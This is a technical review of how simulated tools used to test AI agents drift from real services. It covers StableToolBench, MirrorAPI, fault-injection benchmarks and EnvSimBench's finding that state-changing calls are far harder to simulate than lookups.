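# Simulated Tools in Tests of AI Agents: How They Drift from Real Ones, and What Keeping Read-Only Tools Real Gains and Loses

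## What a simulated tool is and how its answers can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by operating other software. The model produces only text, but some of that text is a tool call, which names a function and supplies its arguments. An airline's customer-service agent might write get_booking("QX4T7M"). The surrounding program runs the function and adds the result (passenger, flight, fare, status) to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a reply to the customer. Tasks can take many steps. The reference solutions have a median of 17 tool calls in *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on simulated office and consumer services.

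Each tool reads or alters its backend state, which is data such as bookings, seat maps and balances. The agent never sees this data directly. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of test and training environments by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), therefore treats the state as hidden, so the agent has to choose each action based on its earlier calls and their results.

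A test needs something to answer the calls, and the real airline system is usually a poor choice. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites service fees, rate limits (caps on how often a program may call a service), and effects that are hard to undo, such as a sent email or a placed order. For a company's own systems, *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) adds that a test could alter real customers' data and that there is often no isolated copy to test on. Live services also change between runs, as Yang and colleagues note, so scores from different dates are not comparable. Dedicated test accounts help only partly, because someone has to create linked records across several services, restore them before every run, and get past controls that block automated sign-ups.

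Testers therefore often use a tool simulator, meaning code or a language model that answers tool calls in place of the real tool.

### Four kinds of simulator

The kind that takes the most work to build is hand-written code with its own database. MultiVerse, which engineers wrote with help from coding agents, imitates 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and the payment service Stripe, with 809 tools in all. The same calls from the same starting data always produce the same outcome. About 33,000 unit tests cover 88% of the executable statements, but they mostly check the code against the services' documentation. Google Calendar is the only service whose behaviour the developers matched to captures from live accounts.

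Replay is simpler. The system records what the real tool returned and returns it again when the same request comes in. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, does this for flight and train searches. It puts a call's arguments into a standard form, looks for an exact match in a store of past responses, and contacts live services only while building that store. Replay has no stored answer for a request that nobody recorded. In replay mode, the system in *Beyond Task Success* (2026) then returns a "replay miss". *Firefly* (2026) passes near matches to a language model, which returns the recorded answer if the two requests mean the same thing (a singular and a plural search term, say) and otherwise rejects the call with an error. Of the responses that reached its agents, 78.9% were byte-for-byte copies of real ones. Replay also handles changes badly, because a store indexed by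 request alone will still return "confirmed" for a booking after the agent cancels it.

A prompted language model has neither limitation, at least in principle. The tester gives a general-purpose model the tool's description, the call and some background on the scenario, and the model writes a plausible response. The customer-support benchmark above simulates 281 tools from a production catalogue this way. Keeping the answers consistent takes extra work. Gecko, for example, keeps a running text summary of the task. If the summary says "apples in cart: 3" and the agent successfully removes one, the next response starts from two apples.

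The fourth kind is a model trained on real responses. *ParaAgent* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 241,949 pairs of real requests and responses. Fixed rules check each call before it reaches the model, and a cache holds real responses along with the model's own earlier outputs. Simulators often combine the four kinds in this way. Li and colleagues divide environments into just two groups, those that run on explicit code and those that run on a learned model. Code is more reliable, but a model extends more easily to tools that nobody has programmed.

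### States, observations and read-only tools

To describe what a simulator has to get right, let s be the backend state and a the call. The real tool returns an observation O(s, a), which the agent reads, and leaves the backend in a new state T(s, a), which the agent does not see. This notation follows *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), which also includes runtime inputs such as the clock.

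A read-only tool is one for which T(s, a) = s, whatever the state and the arguments. Looking up a booking is read-only and cancelling it is not. On the web, GET and HEAD requests are read-only by convention, and the tool-selection experiment in *From Relevance to Validity* (2026) admits no others. It still ran them on a simulator, so "read-only" describes what a tool does to the data and leaves open whether a test runs it for real. (The hybrid setup runs read-only tools for real and simulates the rest.)

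A simulator replaces all three terms with its own state, its own way of producing observations and its own way of updating. Drift is any difference between what it returns or records and what the real tool would have returned or recorded. The agent sees only the returned text. Suppose the agent cancels a booking and the simulator replies "Booking cancelled", exactly as the airline's system would have, but leaves the record marked as confirmed. The agent cannot notice the error until a later call uses that record. *EnvSimBench* therefore scores the reply and the resulting state separately.

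### Where drift comes from

Suppose a customer has booking QX4T7M from Lisbon to Oslo, on a fare that refunds only the airport tax. The agent looks up the booking and then cancels it. The simulated answers can go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different fix.

The first is missing data, meaning the simulator has no copy of s. A prompted model asked to look up a booking it has no record of can still return a well-formed one, perhaps in another passenger's name and on a refundable fare. Code with an empty database would return "not found", which is just as wrong but easier to notice. Neither error shows that the simulator handles bookings badly in general. *MCP-Persona* (2026), which compares simulated tools with real ones, rules out missing data by reconstructing the state before each recorded call and loading it into the simulator, so any remaining difference comes from the simulator's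 logic.

Wrong logic means that the simulator has the right record but misapplies T. The cancellation should change the status, free the seat and refund the tax, but the simulator might refund the whole fare or leave the seat occupied. Simulators that don't use a language model can also have wrong logic. Yang and colleagues disclose the simplifications in their simulated services. Refunds in the simulated Stripe succeed immediately, and a merge in the simulated GitHub takes the files from one branch when it should combine changes from both. Their travel-booking service has a static seat inventory, so no other customer takes the last seat between the agent's search and its purchase.

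Simulated tools can also leave out the faults of real ones. A real reservation system sometimes times out halfway through a cancellation, and the caller cannot tell whether it went through. An agent tested on a simulator that always answers promptly and completely never faces that problem. MultiVerse by default leaves out outages, quota errors and transport failures. Its developers built a component that injects errors at random, but removed it from the evaluation code, partly because it would have added noise to the scores. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business workflows, does include a controlled tool failure in 264 of its 3,220 test variants.

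The last source of error is the simulator's age. The simulator matched the airline's system on the day someone wrote or recorded it, but the airline has since introduced a cancellation fee or renamed a field in its responses. This is hard to avoid altogether, because a repeatable test needs frozen data and rules, and these go out of date. Testers can refresh a replay store by recording again, but with hand-written code someone has to notice the change and reprogram it.

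*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides mismatches into gaps in observation, action, transition and reward. This division comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, where *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) had already set it out. It sorts mismatches by where they appear, whereas the four sources above sort them by cause. Missing data appears as a wrong observation, wrong logic and missing faults are mostly transition gaps, and age can enter anywhere. The action and reward gaps extend beyond the simulator's answers. The action gap concerns the choice of tools on offer, which is often tidier in a test than in deployment, and the reward gap concerns factors such as delay and fees that a test score leaves out.

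The same paper defines the overall gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score in reality. A gap of zero does not rule out drift. If a simulator fails five good runs and passes five bad ones, the errors cancel in the average.

### How small errors change a verdict

Even a fairly accurate simulator will often give a wrong answer somewhere in a long session. Suppose each response is faithful with probability 0.98 and errors are independent. The chance that twenty responses are all faithful is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 0.67, so about a third of twenty-response sessions contain at least one wrong answer. For 95% of these sessions to have no wrong answers, each response would have to be faithful with probability of about 0.997.

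The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is probably false. Errors caused by a single missing record cluster in the sessions that use it, so more of the other sessions are free of errors than the formula predicts. A wrong state has the opposite effect, since it can make every later answer that depends on it wrong. Some errors are also harmless, such as a wrong gate number when the customer wants to cancel.

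Some errors do change the verdict. In the booking example, an agent that reads "refundable" in a simulated response and promises a refund has behaved sensibly, but it fails if the scorer goes by the true fare. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect. They took GPT-4o's solutions to multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and used the official evaluator to label each a success or failure. A language-model judge then graded the same solutions twice, once with results from the real tools and once with simulated results. With simulated results, the judge recognised fewer of the successful solutions (91.3%, compared with 96.7% with real results) but caught the same share of the failures (87.5%).

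A simulated tool can also let a faulty agent pass. For example, an agent that never checks the fare rules may request a full refund and pass because the simulator grants it. An agent with no plan for a timeout will pass every test in which nothing times out. False passes are more dangerous than false failures for anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent, because people usually check the transcript after a failure but not after a pass.

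*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed simulated smart-home scenarios on real devices. An advanced simulator found no failures in all 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second and that no check of the final, settled state could detect. A second simulator never disagreed with the first on the cases they shared, so their agreement was not independent evidence that either was right.

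### Four questions to ask of a simulator

"Is the simulator realistic?" is too vague to test. Researchers have in practice measured at least four different things.

The easiest check is whether a simulated tool's responses resemble real ones, though similar text can still contain an error such as a wrong fare. MCP-Persona uses standard text-overlap measures to compare the wording of simulated and real responses. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) applies a coarser version to whole conversations at the bank Nubank. It converts each conversation into a vector of numbers and measures the distance between the average simulated conversation and the average real one.

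Checking whether a simulated tool's state is correct requires access to the real tool's effects, or at least a trusted record of them. Liu and colleagues did this for *AgentOrch* by running reference workflows through real business software, then replaying the recorded calls one at a time in their simulator. The side effects agreed in 99.32% of cases. This is strong evidence for the calls in the reference workflows, but weaker evidence for the calls an agent makes after it departs from them.

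Alcobaça and colleagues compared four deployed versions of a card-delivery agent, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each, and found a high correlation between the real and simulated scores. Four versions is a small sample, and the scores can correlate closely even if every simulated one is too high. But the purpose was to choose which candidate to try live, and for that it is mostly enough to rank the candidates correctly.

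One test of a simulated tool is whether a judge can tell its results from real ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, asking it either how likely a single tool result is to be simulated or which of two transcripts of the same task came from a real environment. The realism win rate is the share of these paired comparisons in which the judge picks the test transcript as the real one, and 50% means the judge cannot tell them apart. What such a test measures depends heavily on its set-up. At Nubank, seven domain experts tried to identify which of 100 conversations were simulated (half were), but they saw only the dialogue, with the tool calls removed, so this tested the simulated customers far more than the simulated tools.

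The Nubank study covers all of these questions except the second, and it states that its checks do not establish backend fidelity. The omission matters because a simulated tool can do well on the other three questions while its state is wrong. An invented booking for QX4T7M may look real to a judge who has no access to the airline's database.

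## StableToolBench and MirrorAPI: replacing web services that kept failing

A test that uses only real tools has no drift, but it depends on those tools continuing to work. ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, relied on thousands of live web services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer operations such as weather forecasts, sports scores and hotel searches to other programs. Each operation is an API (application programming interface) and counts as one tool in this report. ToolBench's scores soon became hard to reproduce. The attempts to repair it show the problems live tools cause in a test and how well a simulator can replace them.

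### How the live services decayed

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write test calls for ToolBench's APIs and sorted the 16,464 results by their error messages. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded, while 6.4% failed for lack of authorisation and 49.2% for other reasons.

These figures overstate the decay. More than half of the last group (4,247 calls) were parsing errors caused by faults in the benchmark's local copy of the documentation, which the team later fixed. That leaves 4,906 failures, or about 30% of all calls. Roughly half of these were connection failures, a label that also covers timeouts and rate limits. The rest were mostly refused authorisation, missing services and changed parameters. There was no matching scan from 2023, so some of these APIs may never have worked.

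Scores fell as well. On a group of 200 single-tool tasks, ToolBench's developers had reported a pass rate of 57% for ToolLLaMA, a model fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data. Guo and colleagues used the same settings and got 34%. GPT-3.5's pass rate fell much less, from 54.5% to 53.2%. In both cases the agents used depth-first search, so they could back up and try another route when a call failed. Without backtracking, ToolLLaMA's pass rate fell from 25% to 15% and GPT-3.5's from 41.5% to 35.2%.

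Some of this is noise from the grading. ToolBench used GPT-3.5 to decide whether an answer solved the task, and its judgments matched those of human graders on only 68% of a small sample. Three runs of the same depth-first agent on one day had pass rates of 46.5%, 50.5% and 55%. The GPT-3.5 agents' declines are within about this range of variation, but ToolLLaMA's 23-point decline is larger. To test the effect of failing services, the team also switched off 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that still worked. Pass rates fell substantially as more tools were switched off.

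This problem affects any test that keeps some tools live, including the hybrid setup. If a flight-search service breaks between one agent's test and another's, the difference between their scores partly reflects the outage, and a tester who has only the scores cannot tell how much.

### A cache backed by a language model

StableToolBench keeps ToolBench's tasks but puts a server between the agent and the web services. When a call arrives, the server first looks for a stored response from the same API for the same arguments. If it finds none, it tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the API's documentation and up to five stored examples of real responses. The server stores either kind of response, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same answer.

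The store held 164,980 responses in February 2024. It answered about 97% of calls from four agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, and between 76% and 91% of calls from four newer agents. The environment is therefore almost fixed for the older agents, while up to 24% of a newer agent's calls go to live services or to the simulator. A stored response may also be simulated, because the server saves responses generated by GPT-4 Turbo alongside those recorded from real services.

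Storing responses ensures that a repeated call returns the same result, but responses stored at different times can be inconsistent with each other. One search result might date from January and another from February, after prices had changed, so an agent comparing them would see prices that were never available on the same day. A tester who keeps lookups live can avoid this by recording them all at once, but the agent will still need the live service for any request that wasn't recorded.

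The simulator can change too. The same agent's pass rate varied by up to four points when the simulator ran on different versions and settings of GPT-4 Turbo. Guo and colleagues considered this acceptable given the noise in grading, but they listed the dependence on a commercial model as a limitation because its owner may upgrade it.

StableToolBench tested the repaired benchmark by again switching off half of the working tools, this time with the simulator answering in their place. Scores barely changed. GPT-4 with depth-first search, for example, passed 69.7% of tasks with all the tools working and 69.9% with half of them off. This is good evidence that the benchmark is stable, but weaker evidence that the simulated answers are right. GPT-4 Turbo grades the agents' answers without a reference answer, so an agent that accurately reports a temperature the simulator invented can still pass.

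### Why similar embeddings say little about correctness

Guo and colleagues also called 246 real APIs and their simulated versions with the same arguments and compared the responses. They used a language model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the real and simulated responses covered much the same area.

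Such a map gives little evidence that any particular response is correct. Embeddings mostly capture a text's topic and format, so a booking record marked "refundable: true" will usually land close to the same record marked "refundable: false". The map also compares the two sets of responses as wholes, while correctness depends on whether each response fits its call. If someone shuffled the simulated responses so that each call received the answer to a different call, the map would look the same, though nearly every answer would be wrong. The team used the map to support a weaker claim, that the simulated responses were as diverse as the real ones.

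Their human evaluation has a similar limit, because annotators who have only an API's description can't tell whether, for example, the temperature in a response is correct. Three annotators saw real and simulated responses from 70 APIs and judged which looked more like a real one. They often called it a tie, and otherwise tended to favour the simulated response. In a separate check, 90% of 50 simulated responses reasonably followed the documentation.

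The team thought that a simulated weather service only has to return a reasonable temperature. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about training agents in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*. They say what matters is that the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and reports what comes back. This seems right for a single lookup whose value affects nothing else, but it does not hold when the agent's next step depends on the value, as when a customer-service agent reads the fare rules before promising a refund.

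### Training a simulator on real responses

In 2024, the StableToolBench team suggested that an openly available model trained to simulate tools would eventually do so better than GPT-4. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built such a model, MirrorAPI, in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*.

The team collected tools and documentation from RapidAPI and kept the APIs that answered a trial call. Requests written straight from the documentation had turned out simple and repetitive, so a language model first invented realistic situations in which someone might use each API, then wrote requests to fit them. The team sent 200 requests to each API, trying each request up to three times, and recorded the responses.

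They then used keyword rules to remove calls that had failed because of timeouts, rate limits, server errors, missing services or refused authorisation. They kept about 10,000 failures caused by the request itself, such as a missing parameter, so that the simulator would learn to reject bad requests. Next, GPT-4o compared the recordings with the documentation and removed those that contradicted it. Finally, GPT-4o wrote additional request-response pairs in the style of the real ones, partly to add examples for APIs that had few. Including these synthetic pairs, the dataset contained 95,872 pairs for about 7,500 APIs.

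The team set aside 600 pairs for testing and used the rest to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They also trained it on 44,440 examples that included an explanation by OpenAI's o1-preview of how the API probably worked. In normal use, MirrorAPI receives the documentation and the current request and writes the response directly.

MirrorAPI does not receive the agent's earlier calls, so its responses cannot reflect changes those calls made to the backend state. This is enough for currency conversion, but if an agent has just cancelled a booking, MirrorAPI cannot take the cancellation into account. Replay stores, including StableToolBench's, have the same limitation. The results below therefore show how well a model can imitate individual responses, but not how well it can keep track of changes.

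### Seen and unseen APIs

Guo and colleagues compared simulated responses with real ones using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The table gives results for MirrorAPI and for GPT-4o, which simulated the same APIs without special training.

| Test calls | MirrorAPI | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls to APIs seen in training (three sets of 100) | 74.2 to 86.3 | 10.0 to 14.8 |
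| Successful calls to unseen APIs (200) | 35.6 | 13.4 |
| Failed calls to unseen APIs (100) | 89.9 | 10.7 |

MirrorAPI imitates APIs seen in training well, but its score falls by more than half on successful calls to unseen ones. One likely reason is missing data. For an API seen in training, the training pairs may already contain the information a test call asks for, such as a translation service's list of supported languages. For an unseen API, the model has only the documentation and has to make up the records. BLEU doesn't measure how much of the remaining gap comes from missing records and how much from wrong logic.

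Failed calls are easier to simulate because error messages tend to follow a few standard patterns, and the model had seen about 10,000 of them. GPT-4o did badly on these calls. The team's standard simulation prompt tells the simulator to leave the error field empty and give an informative answer even when the parameters are wrong. If GPT-4o received this prompt, its low score may reflect the instructions as much as its abilities. A simulator that follows such instructions will hide mistakes in an agent's calls.

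A second experiment supports the idea that familiarity matters. The team took 110,700 real calls collected for StableToolBench, set aside 200 for testing, and fine-tuned a version of MirrorAPI on the rest. This version scored 84.9 on BLEU, compared with 27.1 for the general version.

The same data illustrate why embedding similarity is a weak measure of correctness. For successful calls to unseen APIs, MirrorAPI's BLEU score was more than twice GPT-4o's, but their average embedding similarity to the real response differed much less, at 69.9 out of 100 for MirrorAPI and 63.1 for GPT-4o.

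A strong general model can also write a very reasonable response that is quite unlike what the real service would have returned. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated how well each response fitted the documentation and the request, with instructions to ignore how closely it resembled the real one. On successful calls to unseen APIs, it rated o1-preview's responses higher than MirrorAPI's (7.67 out of 10, compared with 6.86), but o1-preview's BLEU score, which measures overlap with the real response, was only 19.2.

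### Agent scores in three environments

Testers care most about whether agents get the same scores with simulated tools as with real ones. Guo and colleagues could not use StableToolBench's own tasks to check this, because many of the APIs those tasks needed had gone offline. Instead, they had GPT-4o write new tasks, each based on two to five APIs that still worked. They removed the unsolvable tasks, tried the others on the real services, and dropped any in which an API had failed, which left 158 tasks.

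Three agents (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA) attempted these tasks with the real services, with GPT-4o simulating the services, and with MirrorAPI simulating them. Each agent used both a single chain of calls and depth-first search. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real services throughout, but scores with GPT-4o as the simulator were much lower.

So a capable general model, asked to imitate the tools, made the agents look worse than they were. This seems to conflict with the 2024 outage test, in which GPT-4 Turbo replaced half of the working tools and scores hardly changed. In that test, GPT-4 Turbo had up to five real responses from each API to copy, which may have helped. The tasks, agents and graders also differed between the two experiments.

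MirrorAPI's result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about APIs missing from the training data. The tasks used APIs that were online when the team built its dataset, and the training data covered nearly all of those. The comparison therefore mostly tested APIs that MirrorAPI had seen, where its BLEU scores were 74 or higher.

The scoring was lenient about facts as well. One of the two measures, a completeness score, rates whether the final answer addresses every part of the request. Under the grading instructions, information counts as accurate unless it contains a severe error, so an agent that reports an invented hotel price can score as highly as one that reports the real price. The comparison also used average scores, which can hide errors that cancel out.

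A more basic problem is that every task in which a real API failed had already been removed, so the "real" environment was more reliable than the one ToolBench's agents had faced. MirrorAPI matched the real services, but it was compared with them only on days and tasks when they worked.

### What the filtering left out

Keyword rules removed most service failures from the training data, and GPT-4o removed responses that contradicted the documentation. Both steps were reasonable, because a temporary outage doesn't show how an API works, and badly documented APIs would have made training harder. But the resulting simulator imitates services that stay up and match their documentation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not simulate connection failures, and suggest adding them through the prompt or by hand.

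Simulated APIs that fail less often could change which agents look best. Depth-first search is most useful when calls fail and the agent has to try something else. On StableToolBench in 2024, it raised ToolLLaMA's average pass rate from 33.9% to 46.6%. With the fine-tuned MirrorAPI as the simulator, the two pass rates were nearly equal, at 22.9% and 22.8%. The team attributes this to fewer API failures, which left less for the search to recover from. The change of grader from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o may also be responsible. When GPT-4o graded old recordings of ToolLLaMA on the live services, where many calls had failed, depth-first search gave no advantage either.

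Adding faults back to a test one at a time measures their effect more directly. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentRobustBench*, using 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks. (An earlier version, *When Simulation Lies*, called the benchmark RobustBench-TC.) They defined 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a documented problem in real agent software or on published research, and sorted them into the four groups described earlier: observation, action, reward and transition. This produced 3,522 disturbed versions of the tasks. The table shows how much accuracy 21 models typically lost.

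| Group | Kinds | Example | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typing errors in the user's request | Under 5 points |
| Action | 6 | A second tool with the same name as the right one | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | 6 | A wrong tool whose name ends in "_Fast" | About 40 points |
| Transition | 6 | The first call returns a timeout | About 30 points |

Only the transition group concerns a tool's responses. The other three groups alter the user's request or the list of tools, which a response simulator doesn't control. The transition group's six kinds of failure closely match what MirrorAPI filters out. Four are timeouts, rate limits, refused authorisation and server errors, all of which the keyword rules removed. The fifth is a message that a parameter is no longer valid, which would contradict documentation that still listed the parameter. The sixth is a malformed response,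 and MirrorAPI's instructions require well-formed ones.

The 30-point loss is therefore a rough measure of what MirrorAPI's tidiness could hide, though it needs adjusting because the benchmark makes the first call fail every time and real services fail much less often. If 5% of calls failed, the expected loss on a task with a single call would be about 1.5 points. But with 17 calls, the median in MultiVerse, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95^17, or about 58%. Zhou and colleagues tested only single-turn tasks, so they could not measure how well agents recover in the middle of a long one.

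The scoring also gives a model full credit if it calls the correct tool again after the error, and none if it gives up. This makes sense for a rate limit, but less for refused authorisation, where trying again rarely helps and telling the user may be the best response. Retrying a state-changing tool can even do harm. If a payment times out after going through, repeating the call may charge the customer twice. A more careful agent would first check whether the payment had succeeded, but this benchmark would give it no credit for doing so.

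Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points to transition errors, while the smaller Qwen3-8B lost 29.3. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only commercial model in the test, lost 27.6. All three are far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better.

Agents seem to have trouble with artificial errors even when the tool itself is real, at least for the one tool tested in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026). The experiment replaced a simulated distance calculator with a live map service, in both training and testing, and then applied a range of disturbances, including error messages and empty responses. The agents showed the same patterns of failure as they had with the simulated calculator.

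### Training on disturbed tools

If clean tools leave agents unprepared, training with disturbances might help. Zhou and colleagues took an existing reinforcement learning recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with disturbed ones. They used the observation, action and reward groups but left out transition errors, to test whether the benefit would extend to a kind of fault absent from the training examples.

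The training reduced the loss from transition errors from 31.5 to 23.1 points, a recovery of about 27%. It also recovered about 26% of the loss from reward disturbances, but it did not reduce the loss from action disturbances. Accuracy on undisturbed tasks stayed about the same.

The failures suggest that the model became more persistent after the new training. Before the training, it failed 808 of the tasks with transition errors, making no second call in 380 of them and a wrong one in 428. Afterwards it failed 702, making no second call in about 240 and a wrong one in about 460. This is a clear improvement for lookups, since a wrong lookup usually does little harm. With tools that change something, an agent that gives up less often but makes more wrong calls could be worse overall.

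Most of the loss remained after training, and Zhou and colleagues suggest including real error responses in future training. *ParaAgent*, whose simulator builds on StableToolBench's approach, does something similar with a rule-based component that deliberately returns rate-limit errors and network failures in 5% of calls when generating the agent's example sessions. This supplies the missing faults without requiring the language model to learn them, and a tester can set the failure rate to match a particular service, but the simulator still has to answer the other 95% of calls correctly.

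### Newer simulators and unseen APIs

Newer simulators use more data or larger models, but there is little evidence that they do better than MirrorAPI on unseen APIs.

The clearest test of simulated tools, in *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), counts against them. The team trained a simulator with 1.5 billion parameters on invented responses for more than 20,000 tools, trained agents with it in place of real tools, and then tested those agents with the real ones. For web search, which resembled tools in the simulator's training data, these agents reached a best score of 0.418, compared with 0.424 for agents trained with the real service. For a document-retrieval tool, the team had removed everything similar from the simulator's training data. Agents trained with the simulator alone reached about 0.34 and then got rapidly worse, while agents trained with the real tool reached about 0.41.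 The simulator had the correct answer to each question when it wrote its responses, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

Agents that trained with GTM for 30 steps and with the real tool for the next 70 also reached about 0.41. A simulator can therefore be good enough for early training even if later training needs the real tool. Ren and colleagues compared their training data with the descriptions of more than 39,000 real tools from an online marketplace and found that just over 20% overlapped. The real tools without a counterpart were often tied to a particular platform, such as Slack or GitHub, and the team considers these inherently hard to simulate without access to the underlying system.

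ParaAgent's simulator has 14 billion parameters, twice as many as MirrorAPI, and its developers trained it on about two and a half times as many pairs. Their experiments measure how well the resulting agent performs but don't test how closely the simulator matches APIs outside its training data.

Tang and colleagues instead used an 8-billion-parameter model with no special training to simulate ToolBench's APIs. Agents trained with these simulated tools improved on several other benchmarks. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, for instance, Qwen3-8B rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. A language-model judge nevertheless gave tool simulation the lowest rating of any aspect of the system, 3.77 out of 5. Agents can evidently learn useful habits from inaccurate tools. Simulated tools need to be more accurate in a test, because an error can directly change the verdict on the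 agent.

Other projects have moved towards checking simulators against real tools. *MCP-Persona* builds its simulators in code after exploring how the real tools behave, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict the responses of several kinds of software. According to *GlobeBench* (2026), the benchmark released with Qwen-AgentWorld pairs such predictions with real outputs. For an unfamiliar web API, though, the best-supported remedy is still to train the simulator on real calls. In MirrorAPI's second experiment, doing so with calls from the benchmark raised the BLEU score from 27.1 to 84.9. This requires recording the service's responses while it still works.

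## EnvSimBench: why changes are harder to simulate than lookups

MirrorAPI's mistakes on an unfamiliar service may come from missing records or misapplied rules, and comparing its responses with real ones doesn't show which. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu and colleagues gave each model the complete backend state and the tool's source code before every call, so most of the mistakes must come from wrong logic rather than missing records.

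### What the models had to predict

The calls come from small programs, called environments, that imitate services such as a mutual-fund manager or a phone-login system. *EnvScaler* (2026) generated these environments automatically as code, because its developers thought language-model simulation was prone to hallucination and inconsistency. A GPT-4o mini agent worked in 191 of them for up to 30 steps each. A Python program executed the agent's calls and recorded every response and the backend state before and after each call.

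From these recordings, Liu and colleagues selected 400 calls in 167 environments. The tool rejected 20 of the calls. Another 80 succeeded without changing anything, as lookups do, and 300 changed between one and twelve entries in the state.

For each call, the model must predict the response and list every addition, modification and deletion in the state. A script applies this list to the old state and compares the result with the recorded new state. Every call starts from the correct state, so a mistake on one call can't affect the next. This makes the task easier than simulating a whole session.

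EnvSimBench uses two scores. Feedback Match is the share of calls for which the predicted response matches the real response, O(s, a), character for character. Config Match is the share for which every entry in the predicted new state matches the real new state, T(s, a).

A call that marks a task as completed shows how the scores can differ. Before the call, task T-002 has the status "in progress" and an empty completion time. The real tool returns "Task 'T-002' marked as completed.", changes the status and fills in the current time. Suppose a simulator returns the same sentence and changes the status, but leaves the completion time empty. This would pass Feedback Match but fail Config Match. The agent can't tell that anything is wrong, but a later search for tasks completed today would miss T-002.

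The models' actual mistakes on this call were cruder. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already completed, although the state in its prompt listed it as in progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 reported that the task didn't exist.

### Results for seven models

Both scores in the table are percentages. The models ran with their reasoning mode off in the main comparison, and the last column shows results from a supplementary run with it on.

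| Model | Feedback Match, no change | Config Match, no change | Feedback Match, change | Config Match, change | Config Match, change, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 100 | 69 | 10 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83 | 100 | 64 | 23 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 100 | 76 | 23 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 | 100 | 73 | 23 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 99 | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 | 99 | 21 | 23 | 22 |
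| GLM-5 | 77 | 100 | 82 | 21 | 22 |

Config Match falls from nearly 100% on calls that change nothing to between 10% and 23% on calls that change something. The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because a simulator that never changed anything would also get 100% on those calls. Feedback Match is the better measure for lookups. It ranged from 65% to 84% on the 80 successful calls that changed nothing, so the models got a sizable share of these responses wrong even though they were given all the data.

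Lookups are still much easier when the response and the state must both be right. The models almost always got the state right on the 80 lookups, so they got both right about 65% to 84% of the time. On calls that changed something, they got both right at most 10% to 23% of the time.

Some of the low Feedback Match scores come from formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, often returned only the message "Security not found" when the real tool wrapped it in a structure with a success flag. With reasoning on, the model's Feedback Match on state-changing calls rose from 12% to 61%.

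*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) had already found this difficulty with changes, reporting that GPT-4 was at most 59.9% accurate on text-game steps in which the state changed.

### More changes, fewer correct states

The seven models' Config Match was between 0% and 4% when exactly five entries changed, and between about 3% and 12% across all calls with five or more changes. Liu and colleagues call the drop to these scores the "state-change cliff".

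Some groups in the original benchmark were tiny. For example, only four calls made twelve changes each. Liu and colleagues therefore built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes, and the drop appeared there too. Config Match was 53% to 81% for one change, 22% to 39% for two, and 1% to 6% for five. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 95% interval was 72% to 88% at one change and about 2% to 10% at five, so chance in which calls were selected can't explain the difference.

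Part of this drop occurs because Config Match requires every change to be right. In the larger set, the models averaged about 68% for a single change. If each of five changes independently had the same chance of being right, the models would get all five right about 14% of the time. The actual average was 4%, so calls with five changes are harder than that calculation predicts.

The number of changes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Scores recovered somewhat at seven changes, to between 6% and 24% in the larger set. In the original benchmark, when models got a call with many changes right, the changes nearly always followed a single pattern. For example, blocking a rental property from 1 to 10 May adds ten entries that differ only in date, whereas verifying a one-time login code changes five entries, each by a different rule.

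### Wrong states behind correct responses

A wrong state often came with a correct response. On calls with three or more changes, Liu and colleagues report that this was true of 50% to 64% of wrong states for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their detailed results imply a higher share for two of these models. GLM-5 gave the right response on 198 of the 250 calls but the right state on only 42, so at least 156 of its 208 wrong states, or 75%, must have come with a correct response. The same calculation gives at least 69% for GPT-5.4.

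In these cases neither the agent nor a tester who reads the transcript can notice the error at the time.

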